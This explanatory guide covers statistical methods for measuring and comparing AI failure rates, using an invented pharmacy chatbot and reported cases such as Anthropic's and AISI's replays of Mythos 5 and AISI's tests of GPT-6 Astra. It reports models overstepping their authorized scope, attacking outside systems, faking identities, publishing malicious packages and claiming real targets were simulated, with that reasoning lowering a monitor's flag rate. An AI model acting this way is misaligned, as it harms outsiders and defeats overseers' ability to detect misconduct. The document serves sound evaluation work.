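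AISI ran its own replays and got a different result about warnings. When an agent's record grows too long, its software replaces the older parts with a summary. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the run so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that this didn't lower the attack rate.

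Both teams edited the model's context, but one saw a fall of 70 percentage points and the other saw none. Anthropic's edit warned of harm, while AISI's described who the target was. The replays may also have started from different points. "The model ignored warnings" is therefore too vague for an official finding, which should include the exact text of the warning, where it appeared and how often the model attacked with and without it.

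The 83% rate depends on the model as well as the starting point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point. Like the models that took over Brooks's conversation, these three were continuing a record that another model had written.

### Whether Anthropic's own incidents recurred

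Anthropic replayed three of the four earlier incidents from just before a harmful decision, generating one turn each time. It didn't re-run the incidents from the start in their original setting, which would have meant giving the models another route to the open internet.

| Incident | Where the replay started | Went ahead again |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | As it committed to the plan | About 77% |
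| Internal research model's attack on outside systems | As it turned to neighboring computers | Nearly always |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | As it found the company's system | About 83% |
| Early Opus 4.6's attack on outside systems | No replay | Unknown |

These decisions were not rare, at least once the models had reached that point. Opus 4.7's incident had already recurred without any replay, since the model attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same exercise. The failure rate again depends on how failure is defined. For Mythos 5, it was about 45% when Anthropic let the model take five more turns from the same point and counted actions outside the test environment.

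Anthropic also wrote sentences into the internal model's reasoning at the point where it had originally recognized a real company and backed off. In unedited replays, it backed off 5.5% of the time. A sentence stating that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%, one stating that it was a simulation lowered it to zero, and a neutral one raised it to 14%. Part of the rise from the neutral sentence may be chance, but a replay with an edited log still needs a neutral edit for comparison. Otherwise investigators may attribute an effect of interrupting the model to the content of the sentence.

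To measure whole runs, Anthropic built a simulated internet and gave the models an exercise that they couldn't solve within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of theirs. The rates are based on 150 runs, so chance alone can't explain such a large difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models.

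The 82% is Mythos 5's failure rate in a simulated exercise that always combined a task with no solution and an open route to outsiders, not its failure rate in ordinary hacking tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents, six runs in all, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. That is roughly one run in 23,500, and few of the 141,000 can have combined both conditions. Anthropic also warns that the setting is simulated by a model that actively tries to draw out bad behavior, so a fixed setting would probably produce lower rates. The 82% is a fair estimate of how often Mythos 5 fails under both conditions, but Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create them.

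No outsider took part in these replays. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's August risk report for METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. The review is not the result of METR's agreed inquiry into the four incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

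### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognizes a re-run as a test may behave differently than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file with a telltale name.

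They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about who was checking its work. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of transcripts from tests of misbehavior and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three of their measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This is a good reason for the pharmacy to start from logged conversations instead of writing new ones, which a model may more easily recognize as tests.

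A model's belief that it is being tested can raise or lower its failure rate. It may behave better than usual if it thinks it is being graded on safety, or attack more readily if it thinks it is playing a game. Suppose that in 60% of replays an agent believes it is being tested, and that it does harm in 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 26%. If it believes it is being tested in only 1% of real tasks, its failure rate in real use is about 5.4%.

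This correction assumes that the agent's stated belief is honest, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. During the original incident, it treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue. If so, "I thought it was a simulation" is partly a result of that bias, and excluding the runs that contain it would remove many of the most important failures.

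Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who did AISI's replays, similarly recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic is more cautious about its simulated exercise, because the internet there really was fake, so a model that decided so was right. In all the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described either the whole setting or the people in it as fake.

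XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models' lower rates come from better training or from awareness of the test. Replays in simulated settings can't easily distinguish these explanations, since a model that has learned to be careful and one that has recognized the test may take the same actions.

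The model's reasoning can also mislead graders. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Investigators who use a model to grade an agent's runs should therefore have it grade the actions both with and without the reasoning, and have people read the runs where the verdicts differ.

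## Comparing the rate with earlier versions, rival models and people

The pharmacy's chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 7.0% of runs of the incident prompt and 3.0% of runs of the rewordings. Those rates are high enough to justify taking it offline, but they don't show that anyone did something wrong in building or running it. Every chatbot on the market might get paracetamol doses wrong about as often, or this one might have rarely made the error until somebody changed it in the spring. To find out, the investigator needs a comparison rate, which is the failure rate of an earlier version, another model or people on the same prompts.

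If the earlier version failed less often, one of the changes since then probably caused the errors. If a competitor's model does better under the same conditions, the developer could have offered something safer. Pharmacists are the right comparison for judging whether the chatbot has left customers worse off. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, since a new version could fail five times as often as the old one and still make fewer mistakes than pharmacists.

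### Running two versions side by side

If the developer kept the version that the chain used until the spring, the investigator gives it the same 40 rewordings, 50 times each, at the same temperature. She then mixes its answers with the current version's in random order, removes anything that reveals which version wrote them, and has the pharmacists grade them all. If they graded the old version's answers a month after the new ones, any change in their strictness would look like a difference between the versions.

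The earlier version fails 12 times in 2,000 runs, or 0.6%, against 3.0% for the current one. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, and it needs its own interval. For independent runs, with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, the interval is

$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Checking whether the two versions' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. Suppose the earlier version fails 20 times in 500 runs of the incident prompt, a rate of 4.0% with an interval of 2.6% to 6.1%. The current version's interval is 5.1% to 9.6%, so the two overlap. But the formula gives an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points for the difference, which excludes zero.

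For the rewordings, the formula gives 1.6 to 3.2 points. Like the naive interval for a single version, that is too narrow for a claim about customers in general. A method called the bootstrap corrects this by resampling whole rewordings:

1. For each of the 40 rewordings, note how many times each version failed.
2. Draw 40 rewordings at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
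3. Calculate the difference between the two versions' failure rates on the rewordings drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If 11 of the earlier version's 12 failures came from the six rewordings on which the current version failed most often, the interval for the difference between their failure rates is about 1.2 to 3.8 points. If each version had been tested on its own set of 40 rewordings, with the same spread of failures, the interval would have been about 0.5 to 4.3 points. Using the same rewordings for both versions narrows the interval because an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, so the difference between them varies less.

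She should compare the refusals too, in case one version fails less often only because it refuses more.

Even a clear difference in failure rates doesn't show which change caused it. If the developer updated the model in the same week that the chain moved its leaflets to a new library, the investigator can run all four combinations of old and new model and library on the same rewordings.

| | Old leaflet library | New leaflet library |
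|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| New model | 0.7% | 3.0% |

Nearly all the increase comes from the new library, so the chain has more to explain than the developer. If the investigator had compared only the two versions that customers used, the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, she might have blamed the model.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Telling two systems apart usually takes more runs than measuring one of them. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. At the 95% level, the number of independent runs needed for each system is

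$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 0.84 is the value that gives 80% power.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent runs of each system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |

In the first four rows, one system fails twice as often as the other, and the number of runs needed to detect the difference rises steeply as both rates fall. Testing both systems on the same prompts reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones. If the real gap is 2.4 points and failures are spread across rewordings as unevenly as in the pharmacy case, 2,000 runs per version would detect the gap about 70% of the time with separate sets of rewordings and just over 90% of the time with a shared set.

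Close rankings of commercial models are often based on far too few runs. AISI measured how often five models cheated in hacking exercises by taking shortcuts or forbidden actions, and The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate came from 67 cases in 475 runs. A few hundred runs per model can be enough to distinguish the highest rate from the lowest. But distinguishing GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% from GPT-5.5's 11.4% would take about 11,500 runs of each, so their order means little. For very rare failures, rankings can reverse as samples grow.

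The same results help show whether a developer could have done better. All five models cheated, so a developer whose model cheated 12% of the time could fairly point out that its rivals' models also cheated. But the best model cheated little more than half as often as the worst, so the developer couldn't claim that the problem was unavoidable.

### The prompt that one system has already failed

Investigators chose the woman's prompt because this chatbot failed on it, not because a competitor's did. That choice can make all these comparisons unfair, and extra runs won't fix the problem.

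Suppose a chatbot's failure rate varies from prompt to prompt according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5. The average rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5), or 5%. Half of the prompts fail less than 2.4% of the time, and one in ten fails more than 13.6% of the time. If a prompt picked at random fails the first time it is run, that failure adds one to the first parameter, so the prompt's expected failure rate becomes 1.5 / (1.5 + 9.5), or 13.6%.

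A rival chatbot that is equally good overall, but has unrelated weak spots, would be expected to fail on that prompt 5% of the time. So, on average, re-running prompts taken from incidents makes the investigated chatbot look nearly three times as bad as an equal competitor. More runs narrow the intervals and make the false difference look more certain.

The size of the effect depends on how much the rates vary between prompts. If the average rate is $\mu$ and the variance between prompts is $\sigma^2$, the expected rates after one failure are

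$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} \quad\text{for the failed system, and}\quad \mu + r\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} \quad\text{for its rival}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' rates on the same prompts. In this example $\sigma^2/\mu$ is 8.6 points. If $r$ is 0.5, the rival's expected rate is 9.3%. Versions of one model probably share many of their weak spots, so the effect should be smaller for an earlier version than for a competitor.

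The 7.0% for the incident prompt is still the right figure for the risk the woman faced when she typed her question, and the earlier version's 4.0% is a fair estimate of what her risk would have been in the winter. How the prompt was selected matters when someone uses it to argue that the whole chatbot is worse than another.

The same effect can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the new version is no better overall but has different weak spots. Its expected failure rate on the incident prompt drops from 13.6% to 5%, so the company can report that it cut the failure rate by almost two thirds.

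The best remedy is to use fresh prompts, which the investigator draws from the logs without looking at the answers. Rewordings of the failed prompt aren't fresh enough, because they ask about the one subject on which the chatbot is already known to fail. Suppose she picks 2,000 questions about medicines other than paracetamol and runs each once on both versions. If the current version fails three times and the earlier one twice, the spring changes damaged the chatbot's answers about paracetamol but had no detectable effect on its answers about other medicines.

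She can compare two competing products by testing both on equal numbers of prompts from each one's failures. In the example with unrelated weak spots, each chatbot would fail 13.6% of the time on its own failures and 5% on the other's, so both would average 9.3%, correctly showing that they are equally reliable. She is unlikely to get a competitor's incident logs, but she can search for failures in both products using the same number of runs, then test the prompts she finds with new runs.

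She should leave the original wrong answer out of the count, although with 500 runs, including it would only raise the rate from 7.0% to 7.2%.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models that avoids some of these problems. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios based on recent incidents. In each, the model under test was given a hard hacking exercise, usually with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and appeared to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so no real systems or people were at risk. The researchers switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, ran each scenario five times, and counted the runs in which the model tried to get malicious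 code into an outside software project.

In UK AISI simulations, Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 ran none, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

Chance can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Each model had about 500 runs, five for each of 100 scenarios. Even if the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent runs per model, the interval for the difference would be about 13 to 33 points.

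The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios written by a model that had guidance on which situations were likely to provoke this behavior, so it isn't how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary security tests. It also isn't the rate for OpenAI's product, whose safeguards would probably have blocked much of the activity. The true rates in these scenarios may be higher than measured, because some runs used up their allowance while the model was stuck at an earlier stage.

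Astra also commented on flaws in the simulation more often than the other two models, which may explain part of the difference, though Souly and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the increase to this. They still consider the behavior worrying, partly because Astra often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real.

Asking for permission may also have raised Astra's rate. On the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Sol never asked. The software always replied with a standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have lowered Astra's rate without affecting Sol's, but the automatic reply is realistic for agents that work unsupervised.

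Those ten scenarios also show how selection can raise a rate. Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs on them. If those runs are part of the main result, the rate in the other 90 scenarios was about 27%, roughly half as high. Adding a sentence that put everything unlisted out of scope cut the ten-scenario figure to 4 of 49 runs. This comparison is sound because the model and scenarios stayed the same, but it applies only to scenarios in which Astra is unusually likely to attempt the attack. Souly and colleagues partly selected another set of scenarios for high rates of misbehavior by Sol, and they warn against comparing its results with the main ones.

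OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built one test from the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a hard or impossible task and has the chance to go beyond its authorized target. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another OpenAI simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehavior over 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73.

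| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated exercises | 6.3% | 29.2% | Scenarios modeled on attacks on open-source projects |
| OpenAI's scope test | 48% | 0% | An incident in which Sol had taken part |
| OpenAI's task simulation | 73 flags | 34 flags | 54,218 simulated tasks |

If both models did the same 54,218 tasks, Astra probably behaved better in that simulation, even though it received more flags for searching for credentials. Two models equally likely to be flagged would each get about half of the 107 flags, and a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would be very unlikely.

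The scope test is weaker evidence. It was based on a failure that involved Sol, which biases the comparison against Sol. A developer that has studied an incident will also train its next model to avoid repeating it, and that model may do perfectly on a test based on the incident but fail in a slightly different situation. Astra did badly on AISI's scenarios, which were different. A report can defensibly call Astra either safer or more dangerous than Sol, but only if it names the test.

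AISI's July incident allows an even weaker comparison. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls the tally of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by Sol "a count, not a rate", because AISI's report doesn't show that the two models ran under matching conditions. Dividing by the number of runs, as in the 20.9% and 2.9% given earlier, doesn't solve that problem.

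### Matching Waymo to human drivers

Comparing a machine with people is harder because the two rarely do the same work. The argument over Waymo's driverless taxis is a useful precedent. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company publishes how their crash rate compares with that of people driving the same distance in the same areas.

Comparing automated cars with human drivers requires counting the same kinds of crashes for both. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied US crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes involving automated driving were likely serious enough for a police report (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Statistics on human drivers come mostly from police reports, so counting all 736 would have inflated the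 automated cars' total about 4.5 times. After adjusting for this difference, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers', at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, TechSpot reports.

Place matters just as much. In a Japanese edition of Waymo's figures, the human benchmark for crashes with injuries is 2.04 per million miles in Phoenix and 7.91 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.88, which is 89% below the local benchmark but only 57% below Phoenix's. IIHS compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from the same places and period, but the human miles may still include different roads, hours and weather. The Drive considered the limitations of the data the real lesson of the study.

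Small numbers are again a problem when the harm is rare. In Atlanta, a typical driver covering Waymo's 5.4 million miles would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none. Such a driver would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this comparison is very weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Waymo's 86% reduction in all injury crashes there is statistically significant because those crashes are more common.

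Better data also can't settle which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while reading their phones. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis may reasonably use that average, since those drivers are on its roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a stricter benchmark.

### Comparing a chatbot with pharmacists

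The pharmacy's investigator faces the same choices. If customers would otherwise have asked the pharmacist, the pharmacist is the right benchmark. If most would have read the packet, the chatbot has to do better than the packet. With a 3.0% failure rate it probably doesn't, because the correct limit is printed on the packet. The chain could ask a sample of users what they would have done without the chatbot.

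To measure the human rate, she can have trained callers phone many branches with the same 40 rewordings. Pharmacists should be free to ask their own questions, because that is part of what they do well, and the callers need prepared answers to the likely ones. Other pharmacists then grade transcripts of the calls, mixed with the chatbot's answers, by the same definition of failure. If staff gave a dangerous limit in 1% of calls, she would need about 760 calls to distinguish that rate from the chatbot's 3.0%.

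In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues published a comparison of ChatGPT and doctors in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took 195 medical questions that people had posted on a public Reddit forum, each with a doctor's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know the source of each answer preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of their evaluations.

That result would be little use to the pharmacy. The doctors were answering strangers on a forum, often briefly, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say in a consultation. The chatbot's answers averaged about four times as many words, which could have revealed their source to the evaluators and may also have impressed them. The main problem is that the study rated quality and empathy but didn't report how often the doctors and the chatbot gave advice that could put someone in hospital. A long, kind answer that allows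 6 grams of paracetamol might well have scored highly.

Equal failure rates wouldn't make the chatbot and the pharmacists equally risky either. A pharmacist who misremembers the limit misleads only her own customers, and a colleague may overhear and correct her. When the chatbot fetches the wrong leaflet, the fault affects customers at every branch at once and continues until someone notices it in the logs.

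## Why developers, plaintiffs and journalists report different rates

Once the pharmacy case becomes public, a reporter, the woman's lawyers, the chain and the developer may each publish their own accurate failure rate for the chatbot, and the highest could be thousands of times the lowest. Much of the gap arises because they divide the number of failures by different totals.

### One chatbot, four correct rates

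Suppose a reporter tries each of the investigator's 40 rewordings of the paracetamol question up to 50 times, stopping when the chatbot gives a dangerous dose. If he gets the investigator's results, 16 of the 40 rewordings produce a dangerous dose, and he can truthfully write that the chatbot gave dangerous advice on 40% of his questions. The investigator divides the 60 dangerous answers by all 2,000 runs and gets 3%.

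The chain divides the 600 customers a year who get a dangerous answer at that rate by all the messages its chatbot handles. The chatbot also tracks orders and books flu jabs, and its million questions a year take about six million messages, including greetings and follow-ups. This gives a rate of 0.01%.

| Who is counting | Failures | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 16 rewordings that failed at least once | 40 rewordings, up to 50 tries each | 40% |
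| Investigator | 60 dangerous answers | 2,000 runs | 3% |
| Chain's customer service | 600 customers | 300,000 people who used the chatbot | 0.2% |
| Chain's press office | 600 dangerous answers | 6 million messages | 0.01% |

The reporter's figure depends on how many times he tried each rewording. If he had stopped after ten tries of each, he would have got roughly 20%, and after one try about 3%. The press office's figure depends on what else people use the chatbot for. If the chain added a branch finder that doubled the number of messages, the rate would fall to 0.005%, but customers would be no safer.

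A customer about to ask the question needs the 3%. The 40% is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how many wordings can trigger the fault, and the 0.01% to a manager deciding how many people to hire to review messages. Anyone who hears only "40%" or "0.01%" will probably take it for the customer's risk, and so overestimate that risk by a factor of 13 or underestimate it by a factor of 300.

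### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included Exhibit J, a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI replied that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them and had used "deceptive prompts", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. The New York Times' *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024) argues that the Times had simply given the model the opening words or sentences of its own articles.

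Both sides could be right. If a hundred examples took between 20,000 and 90,000 attempts, between 0.1% and 0.5% of the attempts succeeded. That rate is far too low to suggest that ordinary users often see Times articles, but a model that can write out a long passage even once in 1,000 attempts has almost certainly memorized it. The exact-probability method for memorized text could have measured the rate without a dispute over the number of attempts.

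The Times also didn't hand over its full record of attempts. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking the judge to order the paper to produce the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Only OpenAI's logs could show what users had seen. The publishers (the Times and four other news organizations or groups) asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the matching conversations. OpenAI would have determined what counted as a reproduction through its choice of search terms, and the publishers couldn't have looked for any that the search missed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the whole sample in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge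 Affirms* (2026).

The results appear in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed in September 2026. OpenAI's lawyers chose which of the publishers' figures to cite.

| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Logged conversations with word-for-word copying | 24 in 20 million (0.00012%) |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News group | Copying in ChatGPT logs | 0.00011% |
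| OpenAI's expert | Answers with copying, from prompts about 710 random articles | 0 in over 68,000 |
| OpenAI's expert | Share of the text of 19 articles that over 9,400 adversarial prompts extracted | 2.3% on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Share of their articles that over 250 million prompts partly extracted | Under 2.6% |

The two sides' rates from the logs are close. The Times and Daily News rate would be 22 conversations in 20 million, and OpenAI's would be 24. An expert for another publisher, The Intercept, got 0.000002%, or one in 50 million. No whole number of conversations in a sample of 20 million gives that rate, so the expert must have divided by something else, perhaps the number of individual messages or a larger set of logs.

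The 2.6% in the last row may represent many articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* gives the number of articles at issue in its title. If these three publishers own ten million of them, 2.6% is 260,000 articles. But the publishers' experts extracted an average of less than 4.4% of each article in that 2.6%, or fewer than 44 words of a 1,000-word story.

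Even for the 24 conversations, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. OpenAI's lawyers argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. That leaves fewer than 2,000 that did, and 24 out of 2,000 is 1.2%. The lawyers gave the round figure of 99.99% before the experts had searched the sample, so the 1.2% is very rough. But it is closer to the rate the publishers want to know, which is how often someone who asks for their journalism gets a copy of it.

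The rate also depends on what counts as copying. The publishers complain of close summaries as well as verbatim text, but the 24 cases include only verbatim text. OpenAI points out that Judge Stein has ruled that sharing facts doesn't make two texts similar enough to infringe.

The publishers also say the sample is unfair. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the selected conversations, replaced them with others, and replaced a further 731,402 after a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, though the two figures add up to closer to 9%. They add that too few of the remaining conversations involve web searches by ChatGPT, and that heavy redaction made the text hard to search.

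The substitutions alone can't have hidden much copying. If the missing tenth had copied articles ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 2.3 conversations per million instead of 1.2. The bigger uncertainty comes from the billions of conversations that, according to the publishers, OpenAI deleted before anyone drew a sample. Many were temporary chats or ones users had chosen to delete, and people may use those differently.

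The product also changed during the period. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it had a filter to block copied text. A rate from those logs would show how often the model copies text without the filter. But the publishers say these older logs contain no web searches, and copying an article the chatbot has fetched is a different fault from copying one it has memorized.

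*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the court's preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search its logs. Both sides asked Judge Stein in September to decide central questions without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that they were still waiting for a ruling. The publishers' request covers only the training of the models, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), so the judge may rule on it without settling how often ChatGPT copies articles.

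### Getty Images and Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Some of the generated images carried distorted copies of the Getty or iStock watermark, and Getty claimed that this infringed its trademarks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on November 4, 2025.

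Getty's lawyers and its expert witness designed experiments in which particular prompts produced watermarks, according to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025). Stability accepted that users could get some versions of its model to produce them, but it called the prompts contrived and argued that Getty had to prove that watermarks had appeared "in the wild".

Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports that the judge agreed to decide first whether any user in the UK had ever received an image with a watermark from any version of the model. One such user was enough to answer yes, so she didn't need to determine a failure rate. She considered each version separately. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty succeeded on some early versions but couldn't show that any real UK user had generated a watermark with the later ones. The infringement she found was "limited" and "historic".

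An experiment can show what customers received only if its prompts are realistic and someone knows how many similar prompts customers sent. Suppose one image in 10,000 carries a watermark when the prompt describes a news photograph, and UK users sent 50,000 such prompts. The expected number of watermarked images is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Getty could measure the rate, but it had to rely on Stability for much of the evidence about how people used the model.

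The definition of failure mattered as well. Under English trademark law, if a sign is similar but not identical to the trademark, the owner must also show that the public might be confused. A garbled watermark could therefore count as a failure under the test for similar signs but not under the test for identical ones.

Getty had also claimed that some generated images copied its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced those images, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Anyone who repeated the prompts after the block would have measured a failure rate of zero, whatever the rate had been when Getty tested the service.

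### Reuters and Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people, mostly young women, to show them in bikinis. Reuters counted 102 such public requests in ten minutes on January 2. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, so its compliance rate was 21%, or 27% if partial compliance counts.

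X announced new restrictions in mid-January. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people shown had not consented to having the photographs altered. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28.

The 21% came from strangers' requests to Grok's public account on X, while the reporters wrote their own prompts and used the chatbot directly. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the restrictions made Grok worse. Reuters found that the public account had stopped producing such images in large numbers while the chatbot still made them. The restrictions may have worked on the public account but not on the chatbot.

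The fall from 82% to 67% is also weak evidence of improvement. The interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 32 points, so chance could explain it, and Reuters said it couldn't tell whether anything had changed. Even the lower rate was alarming, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused when Reuters gave them the same or very similar prompts.

xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions and sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies". It could have disputed the prompts, or published the number of image requests it received and the share it blocked. Without those figures, nobody outside the company could turn the reporters' 98 prompts into an estimate of how many people Grok had harmed. British and EU regulators, which had opened investigations in January, have the power to demand them.

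### Incentives, and what only the developer knows

Journalists have a story only if an AI system fails. Suppose 20 newsrooms each ask a chatbot the same question 20 times, and it fails 1% of the time. About four of them will see at least one failure, and each of those will probably report a rate of 5%. The other 16 will publish nothing. Each published figure is accurate, but together they suggest a failure rate five times the true one.

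Plaintiffs want a count that matches the damages they can claim. US copyright law allows damages for each infringed work, so the publishers have good reason to count articles, while OpenAI has good reason to count conversations. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) claims billions of dollars. KIRO 7's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that the newspaper has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies.

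A developer usually gets the lowest rate because it divides failures by all its traffic. It may also prefer not to measure the problem, because its opponents can ask for the results. The publishers allege that OpenAI told the court it had no way to search its logs for their articles. They say it had searched its own data for copied text in an internal project called Giraffe, and had collected 78 million conversations without identifying details by June 2023. The project's results are blacked out in the public filing.

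Outsiders can measure how often a prompt fails, but they usually can't find out how many people send similar prompts, how many try again after a refusal, which filters were on that day, or what the company's own monitoring caught. Estimating that a 3% failure rate affected 600 customers, for example, requires this information. A company that responds to a critic's 40% failure rate by citing its own rate of 0.01% should publish the information too, so that others can check its calculation.

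### Reconciling two rates

Suppose the woman's expert reports that the pharmacy's chatbot fails 12% of the time, and the chain's expert reports 0.06%. The investigator can find the cause of the gap in five steps.

1. Each side hands over its prompts, settings, dates and every output, including the acceptable ones.
2. Each side recalculates the other's rate from the other's outputs. If it can't, runs are missing or someone has made an arithmetic mistake.
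3. Both graders grade all the outputs, without knowing which side produced them.
4. The investigator runs both sets of prompts on both versions of the chatbot.
5. She moves from one rate to the other by changing one choice at a time, and records how much the rate changes.

In this invented example, the woman's expert wrote prompts about severe pain, tested the preserved version and counted every answer that allowed more than 4 grams. The chain's expert took paracetamol questions from the logs, tested the repaired version and counted only answers that allowed 6 grams or more. He also divided his count by the number of questions about doses of any drug, a fifth of which are about paracetamol.

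| Change | Rate afterwards | Reduction | Share of the gap |
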